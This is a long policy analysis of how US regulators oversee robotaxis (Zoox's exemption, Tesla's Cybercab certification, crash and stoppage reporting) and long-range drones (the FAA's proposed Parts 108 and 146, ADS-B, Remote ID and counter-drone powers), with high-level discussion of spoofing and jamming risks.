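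Regulators could collect better evidence by measuring how long robotaxis block roads, how long emergency callers wait and how many cars stop together. California already requires companies to report long stops. Waymo voluntarily released the figure for the blackout but still claims confidentiality for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports, so outsiders cannot calculate stops per mile as they can crashes per mile. Waymo also told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that new rules should address. San Francisco's mayor has since asked the state for tighter rules, according to KQED, and Mahmood has demanded an explanation for another traffic breakdown on 4 July.

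## Federal approval for cars without driver controls

Waymo's robotaxis still have steering wheels and pedals, so the company needed no special federal permission to put them on the road. Tesla and Amazon-owned Zoox have built robotaxis without these controls. In July 2026 Zoox became the first robotaxi company with federal clearance to run such cars commercially. Five weeks later Tesla began offering rides in its Cybercab without seeking an exemption, and the federal regulator opened an investigation the same day.

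### Self-certification and rules written for drivers

In the European Union, an authority approves each new type of car before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and then sell them without prior approval. NHTSA can test or investigate the cars afterwards and order a recall. The law forbids companies to sell or deploy a vehicle that does not comply with all "applicable" standards, according to the Federal Register notice *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026).

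Many of these standards assume that somebody is driving. They require a brake pedal, windscreen wipers and a display of the selected gear. One requires a tyre information label on the driver's side, but a car without a driver has no driver's side. Some test procedures are also a problem, because an engineer cannot measure how a car responds to pressure on a pedal if the car has no pedal.

Some of these requirements, such as the one for a gear display, protect nobody in a driverless car. Others serve a purpose that remains without a driver. Wipers keep the driver's view clear, and a robotaxi's cameras also need a clear view. If NHTSA drops the wiper rule for such cars, manufacturers can leave out a part that no longer has a use, but the agency will still need another way to ensure that the sensors work in the rain.

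No federal standard yet covers driving software. Under federal law, a company can therefore install new software in an ordinary car, certify the car and run it without a driver. A company that leaves out the brake pedal needs an exemption, even if its software is better.

### How a temporary exemption works

NHTSA grants two main kinds of exemption. A special exemption covers research, demonstrations and a few similar purposes. A general exemption, often called a Part 555 exemption after the regulation that governs it, allows commercial use.

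An applicant for a general exemption must establish one of the four grounds listed in NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026): complying would cause substantial economic hardship, the exemption would help develop a new safety feature, the exemption would help develop a low-emission vehicle, or complying would prevent the company from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complies. The exemption must also serve the public interest and the aims of the vehicle safety law. NHTSA has to publish the application, invite comments and give reasons for its decision.

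Only small manufacturers can get a hardship exemption, which lasts up to three years. Exemptions on the other three grounds last up to two years and cover up to 2,500 vehicles in any 12-month period, according to NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*. The time limit applies to building the cars, so a robotaxi built on the last day can stay in service for the rest of its life, subject to the terms of the exemption. NHTSA can end or change an exemption that no longer serves the public interest, or that a company obtained with misleading information.

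Zoox used the fourth ground. The word "overall" lets a company offset a missing feature with a better one elsewhere, which is reasonable for a new design. But the car is compared with one that meets the federal standards, which do not require protection against hackers. An applicant could therefore show that its car is as safe as a compliant one on every existing standard without mentioning security. NHTSA could still raise security when it considers the public interest.

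Until recently NHTSA rarely attached conditions to these exemptions, and any it did attach stayed fixed for the life of the vehicle. In June 2025 it announced a more flexible system, in which each exemption comes with an "operational authorization" that sets out where and how the cars may run. NHTSA can revise the authorization as the software improves or problems appear. This speeds up the first decision, because officials need to assess only what the cars can do now. But the public may have less say over later changes. NHTSA plans to publish each new authorization, but its guidance doesn't provide for public comment before a service expands to another city or to worse weather.

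### Zoox's four years to a commercial service

Zoox first tried the route that Tesla has now taken, announcing in July 2022 that it had certified its robotaxi as meeting all applicable standards. In its closing report, NHTSA (2025) called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying the cars itself when an exemption was available. The agency demanded an explanation, opened a formal investigation in March 2023 and inspected two of the cars. Its inspection report of December 2024 listed several apparent violations. Zoox then applied for a special exemption, received it on 4 August 2025 and had to remove or cover every statement that the cars complied.

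NHTSA (2025) attached 28 conditions to that exemption. Zoox could not charge fares or operate in heavy rain or winds above 25 miles per hour, and at first it could run no more than 50 cars at once. A trained remote assistant had to be ready at all times to stop any car. Zoox had to report within five business days any car that sat in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and could not proceed without help. It also had to provide a monthly list of every loss of connection longer than 15 seconds.

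Those last two conditions would help regulators notice mass stoppages like the one in San Francisco, and might also reveal an attack. If someone jammed the cars' mobile signals, the monthly report would show a cluster of lost connections at one time and place, although officials would still have to work out the cause.

On 22 August 2025, Zoox applied for a commercial exemption from parts of eight standards, which cover wipers, defrosting, lights, rear visibility, brakes, windows and two kinds of occupant protection. NHTSA (2026) granted the request about 11 months later, for two years from 31 July 2026. The exemption lets Zoox charge fares if state and local authorities agree. According to Carrier Management, Zoox must keep all its remote operators in the United States, publish maps of where its cars run, and report crashes and inappropriate stops.

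Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law firm's summary, adds that Zoox must tell the agency about major software and hardware releases. The firm also describes a "kill switch" condition that lets NHTSA order every car to stop operating if the agency identifies an imminent danger. Such an order could prevent a great deal of harm after a bad software update, but a single electronic command that stops the whole fleet would also be a target for intruders.

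Zoox's driving record was too short to prove that its cars are as safe as human drivers. Zoox had 105 cars in July 2026, when it recalled all of them because the software might not detect heavy smoke. If each drove 200 miles a day, they would need about 36 years to cover the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed to compare death rates. A fleet of 2,500 would need about 18 months. The cap therefore allows Zoox to collect useful evidence before the exemption expires, if it can build the cars.

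NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that the Zoox's systems exceed the equivalent requirements for a compliant vehicle, but that the agency still wanted "to make sure that the automated driving system will operate appropriately". His remarks suggest that NHTSA was satisfied with the vehicle and is using the conditions to learn more about the software. This approach is defensible for a small fleet, because collecting driving data requires letting the cars drive, but it would be harder to defend for a very large one.

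### Tesla's Cybercab and the word "applicable"

Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. It told NHTSA that it had certified them as meeting all applicable standards and planned to expand gradually. The cars have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA's notice *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will examine the data behind the certification and how far it depended on Tesla's judgment that certain standards did not apply. The notice estimates that the investigation covers 1,000 vehicles. ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026) reported that Tesla was deploying about 1,000 in Austin, but the notice does not say that so many were in service.

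Tesla holds that the federal rules on manual controls do not apply to the Cybercab, according to *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (DaSilva, 2026). There is a reasonable case for this. The law requires compliance only with applicable standards, and under self-certification the manufacturer is the first to judge which standards apply. One could read a rule about brake pedal performance as covering only cars that have a brake pedal. NHTSA has proposed to excuse cars without manual controls from several such rules, which suggests that it does not think the rules make these cars safer.

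The same proposals also count against Tesla, because NHTSA would have less reason to change rules that did not apply. The agency called the brake pedal "required" in its notice on Zoox's application and found apparent violations when it inspected Zoox's cars. But Zoox accepted an exemption before a final decision, so its case did not settle the legal question.

*Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026) quotes Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, who thought the investigation probably showed that the agency was "super frustrated with Tesla". She may be right, but an open investigation is not a finding that Tesla broke the law. This one also does not directly test how well the Cybercab drives, so neither a violation nor an accepted certification would show whether it drives well.

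If Tesla is right, it can build Cybercabs without the annual cap or the conditions that Zoox accepted, and other companies will have little reason to apply for exemptions. If Tesla is wrong, it may have to recall the cars, take them off the road or apply for an exemption.

NHTSA made that last option easier in July 2026 with a rule that lets exemptions cover vehicles built before the exemption takes effect. This is sensible for a company that already has finished cars. The rule also reduces the risk of building cars before applying for an exemption, although NHTSA can still refuse.

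NHTSA issued its inspection report on Zoox 21 months after opening that investigation. At the same pace, it would report on the Cybercab in June 2028. By then, Tesla could have many more Cybercabs on the road, and NHTSA may have changed the standards in dispute.

### The federal framework since 2025

The Department of Transportation announced its framework for automated vehicles on 24 April 2025. The framework aimed to keep existing operations safe, remove unnecessary barriers, and make commercial deployment possible. NHTSA began by extending special exemptions to cars built in the United States. It had previously given them only to imports, which put companies that built cars domestically at a disadvantage.

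Between March and June 2026, NHTSA proposed changes to five standards, on gear displays, defrosting, wipers, tyre labels and brakes. It also plans to revise the standards on mirrors, lights, controls and stability systems. The agency's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* says individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once this work is complete.

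That would save time for everyone, but it could also end much of the oversight that Zoox now receives. Zoox has to meet its conditions only because it needed an exemption. Once the standards accommodate cars without controls, a manufacturer could certify a new model itself and deploy any number, with no federal limits on the weather they drive in and no duty to report long stops. If NHTSA removes the old requirements before it has standards for driving software, the federal government will have less control over these cars than it does today until those standards are in place.

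NHTSA began work on those performance standards in March 2026. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was developing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, in response to a series of mishaps. By then, Morrison had told developers to deal immediately with "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency crews. He expects the first standards before the Trump administration ends in January 2029. A new $5 million research consortium will gather data for the standards over three years, so the data may arrive too late for that deadline unless NHTSA uses interim results.

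The law requires these standards to be practicable and objective, with tests that let a manufacturer determine whether its vehicle passes. Braking distance is easy to test this way, but security is harder to test objectively. NHTSA could check whether a car refuses an unsigned software update, but the result of a trial by professional attackers, like DARPA's, would depend on the attackers' skill.

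The framework also changed crash reporting. Since 2021 a standing order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Before that, NHTSA often learned of them from the news. In June 2025 the agency stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, dropped the monthly reports from companies that had nothing to report, and excluded some crashes that had rarely led to any follow-up. Companies must still report most of the crashes they had to report before.

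From mid-June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. Its contacts with companies between June 2025 and July 2026 contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls, so the order evidently gives officials information they can act on. The totals can't be used to judge which technology is safer because they don't account for miles driven. They also exclude attacks that cause no collision, such as unlocking a thousand robotaxis.

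### What a company must show about security

A manufacturer that certifies its own cars does not have to give NHTSA any evidence about cybersecurity before deploying them. An applicant for an exemption has to submit much more, but NHTSA's list of required information does not include cybersecurity either. The agency suggests that applicants describe their safety case, their process for software updates, their external communications and the number of cars each remote assistant supports. Any of these descriptions could cover security, but NHTSA does not ask for a cybersecurity plan or the results of attack tests.

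None of the published conditions in Zoox's 2025 exemption concerns cybersecurity, although parts of the letter are redacted. Baker Donelson does not list cybersecurity among the main themes of the 2026 conditions. Zoox may well have told the agency more about it in private, since it asked for confidential treatment of parts of its application. Confidentiality could keep useful details from attackers, but it also means the public cannot judge the evidence.

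States can ask for more than the federal government does. California's rules for driverless cars, for example, have required manufacturers to certify that their vehicles can detect and respond to cyberattacks and false control commands in line with industry practice. The certification makes the company responsible for a specific claim, but the state still relies largely on the company's own assurance.

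A full safety case would give regulators more to examine. Suppose a robotaxi company claims that no outsider can make its cars move. It would make a separate argument for each way an outsider might get in, such as through the mobile connection, the company's servers or the remote assistants' accounts. For the accounts, it might argue that an assistant can approve a route but cannot steer. Its evidence could be a list of the commands the car accepts and the results of an outside team's attempts to send others. The company would also state its assumptions, such as that one stolen password is not enough to log in. A reviewer could then test each step. If someone later found a default password on the login server, the company would know which part of its argument had failed.

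The main weakness of a safety case is that the company writes it. A company under pressure may look mainly for evidence that supports its conclusion, and an inexperienced regulator may accept a long document without noticing a gap in it. Independent reviewers can help if they have access to the cars and are free to report what they find.

In June 2026 the United States voted for a UN regulation on driverless cars that requires a valid safety case, a safety management system and monitoring after deployment. The vote did not change American law, and a safety case is still optional in an application to NHTSA.

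### The SELF DRIVE bill and the draft truck law

Congress has tried for years to pass a law on driverless cars. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed an earlier SELF DRIVE Act, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill would have raised the exemption cap in steps to 100,000 vehicles a year and required companies to have a cybersecurity plan for detecting and responding to intrusions and false commands. States would have kept control of matters such as registration, insurance and traffic law, but could not have set their own rules for the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles.

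The 2026 SELF DRIVE bill again addresses the cap, the cybersecurity plan and the override of state law, and provides for a safety case. It had not become law by the end of July, when NHTSA published guidance that still applied the cap of 2,500 vehicles. Baker Donelson wrote after the Zoox decision that efforts in Congress appeared to have stalled.

A safety case and a higher cap make sense together if a company must make the safety case to qualify for the higher cap. The cap limits how many cars a shared software flaw can affect. At 100,000 vehicles a year, the figure in the 2017 bill, one flaw could affect 40 times as many cars from each year's production as it can now. A company should need much stronger evidence to deploy that many cars, and a cybersecurity plan alone would not be enough because it only describes what the company intends to do.

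Lawmakers have gone into more detail on trucks than on cars. A House committee's draft BUILD 250 Act, released in May 2026, would require manufacturers of driverless commercial vehicles to show that each is at least as safe as a comparable vehicle with a human driver. Their safety case would have to include a cybersecurity plan, validation test results and an explanation of how the truck comes to a safe stop. If Congress passed only this draft, federal law would require a cybersecurity plan for driverless trucks but not for robotaxis.

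### Arguments over exemptions and state powers

Sean Duffy, the transport secretary, called Zoox's 2025 exemption "a win-win for safety and innovation", according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Manufacturers and their allies make a similar case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition* cited the group's own estimate that widespread and safe use of autonomous cars could prevent 12,000 deaths and 1.4 million accidents a year. If that is even roughly right, each year of delay means many preventable deaths. But the estimate assumes that the cars are safe, which the regulator has to establish, and it is of little use for judging the first few thousand cars.

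The TTD, which represents transport unions, asked NHTSA to reject Zoox's application. It argued that dependence on software, connections and remote systems creates a risk of malicious interference that in many ways exceeds the risk in an ordinary car, and that Zoox had not provided enough verifiable information to show equal safety. Unions have an interest in protecting drivers' jobs and manufacturers have one in quick approval, but neither interest makes an argument wrong. NHTSA's weather limits and its requirement for published maps partly address the unions' complaint about where the cars would operate, but the public conditions do much less to address their complaint about hacking.

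Safety groups such as Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety have long opposed large increases in the exemption cap while there are no performance standards for the software. The usual reply is that regulators need data from real fleets to write good standards. Both points are sound, and a small exemption with strict reporting addresses them. According to Baker Donelson, NHTSA said it imposed reporting conditions on Zoox to collect such data.

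Lowering barriers can increase trust, depending on the barrier. Dropping the rule on gear displays does not harm the public, but if companies no longer had to report stalled cars, they would save some work and regulators would lose evidence they need. Quick approval does little for trust if a competitor can skip the process, which is one reason the Cybercab investigation also matters to Zoox.

In *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) blames a different obstacle, the lawyers who earn their living from car accidents. Lawsuits can slow a useful technology, but when a company certifies its own cars and no standard covers their software, the prospect of paying damages is one of the few pressures on it before anything goes wrong.

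The dispute over state law may be the hardest to settle. NHTSA wants a single national standard to replace what it calls a "patchwork" of state rules, and manufacturers would understandably rather not redesign their software for each state. Meanwhile, states are writing their own rules. Chenoweth (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, reports public wariness and litigation as driverless trucks move from testing to deployment. States can also act faster than federal regulators, as California did when it barred Waymo from its freeways.

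For ordinary cars, the federal government regulates the vehicle and the states regulate the driver, which is a fairly clear division. In a robotaxi, the software is both part of the vehicle and the driver. A rule that a car must give way to a fire engine is therefore both a traffic law, which states have always written, and a requirement for how the software performs, which the 2017 bill would have reserved for the federal government. Any federal override of state law would need to specify whether such a rule counts as a traffic law or a performance requirement. If the override took effect before the federal performance standards, there might be no detailed state or federal rule.

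## Rules for drones flying beyond the operator's sight

A company needs no prior approval from a federal regulator to run an ordinary car without a driver, but it needs permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly a drone out of its operator's sight. Pilots avoid collisions partly by watching for other aircraft. A drone has no pilot on board, so Part 107, the FAA's rules for small drones, requires the operator to watch from the ground. The operator must also keep the drone in view and give way to all other aircraft, which makes long-distance deliveries and pipeline inspections impractical.

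The FAA can waive the line-of-sight rule for operators who explain how they will detect and avoid other aircraft. By December 2025 it had approved more than 1,000 of these waivers, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The FAA had forecast more than a million commercial drones by that time. Many never need to fly far, but reviewing long-range flights one application at a time is slow for the agency and makes it hard for companies to plan.

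In August 2025 the FAA proposed general rules to replace most of the waivers. Part 108 would cover drone operators and their aircraft, and Part 146 would cover the companies that supply them with traffic data.

### No final rule yet

In May 2024 Congress gave the FAA four months to publish a proposal, and another 16 months to finish the rule. The FAA published the proposal almost 11 months late. Before it did, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2025 to speed up the deployment of drones. The order called for an updated plan for integrating drones into the national airspace, and for the proposal by 6 July 2025. *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025) gives February 2026 as the order's deadline for the final rule.

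The FAA missed both of the order's dates for the rule and then Congress's deadline of 7 December 2026. The next day the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since 10 July (Ryan, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026). Nobody outside the government can yet say what the final version changes. Companies still need waivers or exemptions. The FAA has also widened its trials, announcing in August 2026 that up to eight new participants would join BEYOND, its programme for advancing long-range flights (AirPro News, *FAA Launches BEYOND Phase 2 to Expand Drone Integration*, 2026).

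### Permits, certificates and declared compliance

The proposal covers flights at or below 400 feet by drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds with their load, 24 times the current limit for small drones. According to the FAA's *BVLOS* (beyond visual line of sight) *Fact Sheet*, operators would need approval for each area where they fly. They would have to give the area's boundaries and the approximate number of daily flights, ensure adequate radio coverage, and have a procedure for when they lose contact with a drone.

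Operators with small fleets of lighter drones could get a permit, which the FAA says it could issue promptly. Operators of larger, faster or more numerous drones would need a certificate. The FAA would review certificate applications more thoroughly and require a training programme and a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing risks. The proposal sorts the ground below into five categories by population density. Permits would cover flights only up to the third category, according to the law firm Pillsbury, so flights over the densest areas would need a certificate. No drone could fly over a concert or a crowded park.

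A certified operator would need a supervisor responsible for safety and security, and flight coordinators who oversee the drones and intervene when necessary. Neither role would require a pilot's certificate, which makes sense if software does the flying, since manual flying skill would rarely matter. But coordinators may have to deal with several drones at once when something goes wrong, much like Waymo's remote assistants in the San Francisco blackout. The FAA would decide case by case how many drones an operator could fly together.

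The drones would not need the airworthiness certificate that the FAA traditionally requires of aircraft. Manufacturers would test each design against standards written by industry bodies and declare that it complies, and the FAA would decide whether to accept the declaration. This process would fall between the American and European systems for cars, because manufacturers would do the testing themselves but still need the regulator's acceptance.

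This should be faster than traditional certification, and it lets engineers update a standard without waiting for a new federal rule. It also makes the quality of the standard crucial. A test of resistance to electronic attack can become obsolete when somebody publishes a new attack, whereas a test of how a drone handles wind will stay valid for years. Manufacturers would have to keep their test data and records of each configuration, so the FAA could at least trace which drones share a flaw.

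Small operators worry about the move to Part 108. AVweb's *Part 108's Implications for Drone and GA Safety* reports that many of those with short-range waivers don't know whether they can stay under Part 107 or will have to switch. For a roof inspector who flies slightly out of sight, the new paperwork could cost more than the extra range is worth, and limits on foreign-made drones may also raise the price of the aircraft. AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association, wants the final rule to explain how waiver holders will make the switch and to match its requirements to the risk of each operation. The FAA's main response so far is the permit, which involves a lighter review.

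### Detecting other aircraft

Most of the approved waivers rely on ADS-B, a system that broadcasts an aircraft's altitude, velocity and GPS position at least once a second. Conventional radar updates an aircraft's position only every 5 to 12 seconds. A drone can carry an ADS-B receiver or get the data from one on the ground. One drone company told GAO that its drones can detect broadcasting aircraft a few miles away.

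Detection range matters because aircraft close on each other quickly. If a crop duster flying at 60 metres per second and a drone flying at 25 head towards each other, the gap shrinks by 85 metres every second. Detection at three miles leaves about 57 seconds to get out of the way. A camera that recognised the plane only at one kilometre would leave about 12 seconds.

ADS-B's great weakness is that it detects only aircraft that broadcast their position. Gliders, balloons and many low-flying planes and helicopters do not have to carry it outside certain controlled airspace, and police or military aircraft may switch it off for sensitive missions. Hills can also block the signal at low altitude. Drones are generally not allowed to transmit ADS-B, because so many of them could saturate the frequencies that crewed aircraft use.

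Other sensors can detect aircraft that don't broadcast, but each has drawbacks. On camera, planes are hard to tell from birds and hard to see through cloud. Microphones can be used to identify the sound of a propeller, but they also pick up wind and traffic. Ground radar works at night but limits the drone to the area it covers. Any equipment on the drone adds weight, which makes a collision more dangerous.

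ADS-B is open to the same attacks as AIS at sea. An aircraft whose GPS is spoofed will broadcast the false position, and someone with a suitable transmitter could broadcast the position of an aircraft that doesn't exist. Because drones would always yield, repeated false aircraft could shut down a delivery route without causing a crash. A camera or microphone on the drone could help detect false aircraft, although a distant plane may be real even if the microphone doesn't pick it up.

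Under the proposal, drones everywhere would have to detect and avoid aircraft that broadcast their position, but they would have to detect aircraft that don't only around busy airports (Class B and C airspace) and over the most densely populated areas. Yet officials at the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, told GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way for drones to avoid collisions, partly because of jamming and spoofing. That assessment is hard to reconcile with a rule that would let drones depend on ADS-B across most of the country.

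Stricter rules look feasible, at least for some companies. The FAA has approved one company whose drones detect other aircraft using ADS-B and microphones, then avoid them automatically. GAO doesn't say how often the microphones miss a plane, which regulators would need to know before requiring microphones on all drones.

### Which aircraft gives way

Today small drones must yield to all crewed aircraft. In much of the airspace below 400 feet, the proposal would give drones priority over crewed aircraft that are not broadcasting their position. These aircraft would keep priority near busy airports, over the most densely populated areas, and when taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.

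Crewed-aircraft pilots objected strongly. The FAA received about 3,100 comments on the proposal, and more than half discussed right of way, according to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice that reopened the subject for comment. The pilots' main argument is that they can't give way to a drone unless they know it is there, and a small drone is very hard to see from a moving cockpit. AOPA, which represents private pilots and aircraft owners, wants to keep the older principle that the more manoeuvrable aircraft gives way. It also wants long-range drones to detect every aircraft, broadcasting or not.

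General Aviation News (2025) reported that the Experimental Aircraft Association was particularly concerned about ultralights, seaplanes, helicopters and balloons. Balloons can hardly swerve, and crop dusters have a related problem because they work at low altitude. The crop dusters' trade group, the National Agricultural Aviation Association, said in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the proposed rule's provisions "severely endanger" crewed aircraft at low altitude.

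The FAA had recognized part of this problem. In 2022 an advisory committee recommended that crewed aircraft yield to drones if they lack equipment that broadcasts their position, such as ADS-B. The FAA told GAO that the recommendation overlooked the limitations of low-flying aircraft without ADS-B, and of police and security flights that have permission to turn it off. The exceptions in the FAA's proposal reduce this difficulty, but a police helicopter flying over farmland with its ADS-B off would still have to yield to a drone its crew might never see.

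In reply to the pilots, the FAA says it considered requiring ADS-B on all crewed aircraft below 500 feet but decided against it because of the cost. It wants to let pilots use a cheap portable beacon instead, which would preserve their right of way and work without an onboard electrical system. It also complains that commenters who would rather put the burden on drones offered no solution to the practical problems others raised.

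The beacon is the weak part of that reply because pilots can't yet buy it. The FAA already has performance standards for a simpler position beacon, but no manufacturer has made one, partly because of development costs. Government tests of portable ADS-B devices in 2024 also found that the signal weakens depending on the device's position in the cockpit, the direction it points and the aircraft's construction. These losses multiply, so if each of the three halved the power, an eighth would be left. Because range varies with the square root of power, a three-mile range would shrink to about one mile. In the crop duster example, the warning time would fall from 57 seconds to about 20. The pilot might believe the beacon had secured the right of way when a nearby drone could not yet receive its signal.

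Some pilots also don't want to broadcast their position, because the authorities or anyone with a receiver could track them. One group told GAO that its members feared the FAA or police would use the data to enforce noise rules. The FAA (2025) had refused requests for a longer comment period, but in January 2026 it gave the public another 14 days to answer questions about these devices. It asked whether any already exist, whether they can preserve anonymity, and whether they can warn a pilot when they stop working. A warning light might show that a battery is dead but would not necessarily reveal a weak signal.

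### Traffic management between drones

Drones also need to avoid each other, and air traffic controllers could not use radio to direct thousands of small delivery flights. NASA and the FAA have been developing an alternative in which the operators' computers coordinate the flights and the FAA sets the rules.

An operator first describes a planned flight as a series of volumes, which are blocks of airspace with a start and end time. A traffic service then compares these with the volumes that other operators have already claimed. If two overlap in space and time, the service reports a conflict and the operator changes the newer plan. Several companies can provide this service in the same city, so their systems need a shared directory showing who else has plans nearby.

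Suppose a delivery drone has reserved the airspace between 200 and 300 feet above a street from 12:00 to 12:04. An inspection company wants to cross the same street between 250 and 350 feet from 12:03 to 12:06. The plans overlap for one minute and 50 feet of altitude. Delaying the inspection by two minutes would avoid the overlap. So would flying it 50 feet higher, but that would take the drone right up to the 400-foot limit. Because of that limit, planners can't just keep stacking drones higher when an area gets busy. Making each reserved volume larger allows for wind and position errors, but uses up the space faster.

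Once the drone is flying, the service checks that it stays inside its volumes of airspace and warns others if it does not, which is called conformance monitoring. Under Part 146, companies would need FAA certification and a separate authorization for each service they provide, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. An operator could run its own service or hire one.

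NASA, the FAA and drone companies are testing this around Dallas and Fort Worth, where businesses make real deliveries, often under waivers. The FAA concluded from the trial that the industry can govern much of such a system itself, because the companies agreed to a common standard for exchanging data. GAO's account of the trial doesn't include the number of flights, conflicts or failures, so it offers little support for that conclusion. The participants also had a reason to cooperate while regulators were watching. A company that joins later to compete on price might be less careful.

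If a traffic service fails, drones already in the air still have checked flight plans, which remain safe as long as every drone follows its own. But nobody will get a warning if one strays, and the service cannot clear new flights. The sensible response is to stop launching and let the drones in the air finish or land. The FAA would require operators to report such failures. A failure at one popular provider could ground several companies at once, even if all their drones are working. An operator that runs its own service avoids depending on a shared provider, but still needs other companies' flight plans.

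False data could be worse than no data. A drone with a spoofed GPS position may drift out of its volume while reporting that it is still inside, just as the yacht in the Mediterranean experiment seemed to stay on course. Conformance monitoring would not detect this unless it had another source of positions, such as radar. An intruder who took over an operator's account could also reserve the airspace over a whole district by filing plans for flights that never take place. Limiting how much airspace one account can reserve would reduce the damage.

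An attacker could also do the opposite and delete a genuine plan, so that two drones enter the same airspace. Because drones don't broadcast ADS-B, they may have little chance of noticing each other in time. The FAA has funded a collision-avoidance system for small drones, developed by MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, but officials told GAO that work to adapt it for long-range flights was at an early stage.

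### Security duties and vetting

Under the proposal, drone operators would have to do more on cybersecurity than NHTSA asks of robotaxi companies. They would need policies to keep intruders out of their networks, devices and data. They would also have to prepare for attacks and collect data on how well their defences work. Manufacturers would have to protect their drones from deliberate electronic interference.

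Most of these rules have the same weakness as UN Regulation 155 for cars, because they require a sound process, which does not guarantee a secure system. The duty on manufacturers could be easier to test, since a laboratory could send forged commands to each new version of a drone's software and check that it rejects them. This would be a small step towards the quick validation the White House asked for in 2020. No manufacturer can prevent jamming altogether, so a useful test would also cover what the drone does when it loses its signals.

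The reporting duties may be more valuable than the policies. Operators would have to tell the FAA about unauthorised access to their facilities, networks or data, and about any security breach that makes them lose control of a drone. They would also have to report unplanned landings, lost communications and any flight that causes more than $500 in property damage. Like Zoox's reports of lost connections, these reports could reveal jamming, but they would cover many companies.

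The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) would vet supervisors, flight coordinators and some other staff. It could check terrorist watchlists and immigration status, and use fingerprints to search for criminal records. Package delivery companies would also need a security programme from the TSA. Vetting reduces the risk from insiders but does not stop an outsider who steals a vetted employee's login. The TSA and FAA plan to issue separate final rules at the same time, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), so a problem at either agency could delay deliveries.

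### Remote ID

Remote ID works somewhat like a number plate. A drone broadcasts its identity and position over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and police with a receiver can use the broadcast to find the operator. Every drone flying under Part 108 would need it.

FAA officials told GAO that they did not design Remote ID to help pilots avoid drones, and it would work poorly for that purpose. One research group found that some Remote ID beacons reach far enough to warn a pilot in time to avoid the drone, while others reach only a fraction of that distance and still meet the FAA's standards.

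An unauthenticated Remote ID broadcast, like the messages on the Jeep's internal network, contains nothing that proves who sent it. Anyone with a suitable radio can copy another drone's identity or report a drone that does not exist. Police could then pursue an innocent operator or miss a real intruder among dozens of fake drones. Digital signatures like those on car software updates would help if receivers had a trusted list of keys and rejected replayed messages, but they would not stop an attacker from flying a drone that broadcasts nothing.

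Remote ID is better at identifying careless operators than hostile ones. The FAA nevertheless proposes to rely on it around power stations and other critical sites. Under a separate proposal, Part 74, site owners could request limits on drone flights overhead. Owners would need equipment to receive Remote ID signals, and commercial drones that broadcast a signal and gave advance notice could still cross many of the sites, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Releases Section 2209 NPRM, Two-Tier Framework for Drone Restrictions*. To detect drones that broadcast no signal, a site would also need radar, cameras or microphones.

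### Who may stop a drone

A site owner who sees a suspicious drone generally may not jam it or shoot it down, because federal law treats a drone as an aircraft. The proposed Part 74 would not change this, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes New Regulation to Enable Companies to Request Drone Flight Restrictions*. Even police who acted against a drone risked breaking laws on wiretapping, computer intrusion, radio interference and the destruction of aircraft.

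Congress exempted the Justice and Homeland Security departments from some of these laws in 2018 so they could protect certain sites and assets. It extended similar powers to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies through the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the defence authorization law for fiscal 2026. The two departments issued an interim rule for these agencies in July 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) describes two levels of certification. An officer can qualify to detect and track drones by taking an online course. Most officers need two weeks of residential training at an FBI centre in Alabama before they can disable or seize one.

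Trained officers may act only against a credible threat and in proportion to it, with approved equipment. They must report each action within 48 hours. These limits are reasonable for a new power, but few officers can use it yet. By 1 July 2026 the centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, starting with cities that hosted World Cup events. The local agencies' authority expires at the end of 2031, according to the FCC (2026), the federal communications regulator.

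The main privacy concern is that tracking a drone can mean intercepting the signals between it and its operator. Police could use the same equipment to find out who was filming a protest. Under the interim rule, agencies may not use these powers "solely" to monitor or disrupt people exercising their First Amendment rights, but an agency could get around this limit by naming a second purpose. The departments have asked for comments on how long agencies should keep the data. Congress also requires the Justice Department to report on how local agencies use the powers.

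CTIA, the wireless companies' trade group, has asked the FCC to reconsider four actions on counter-drone equipment and argues that one ruling departs from the commission's own interpretation of jamming, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026).

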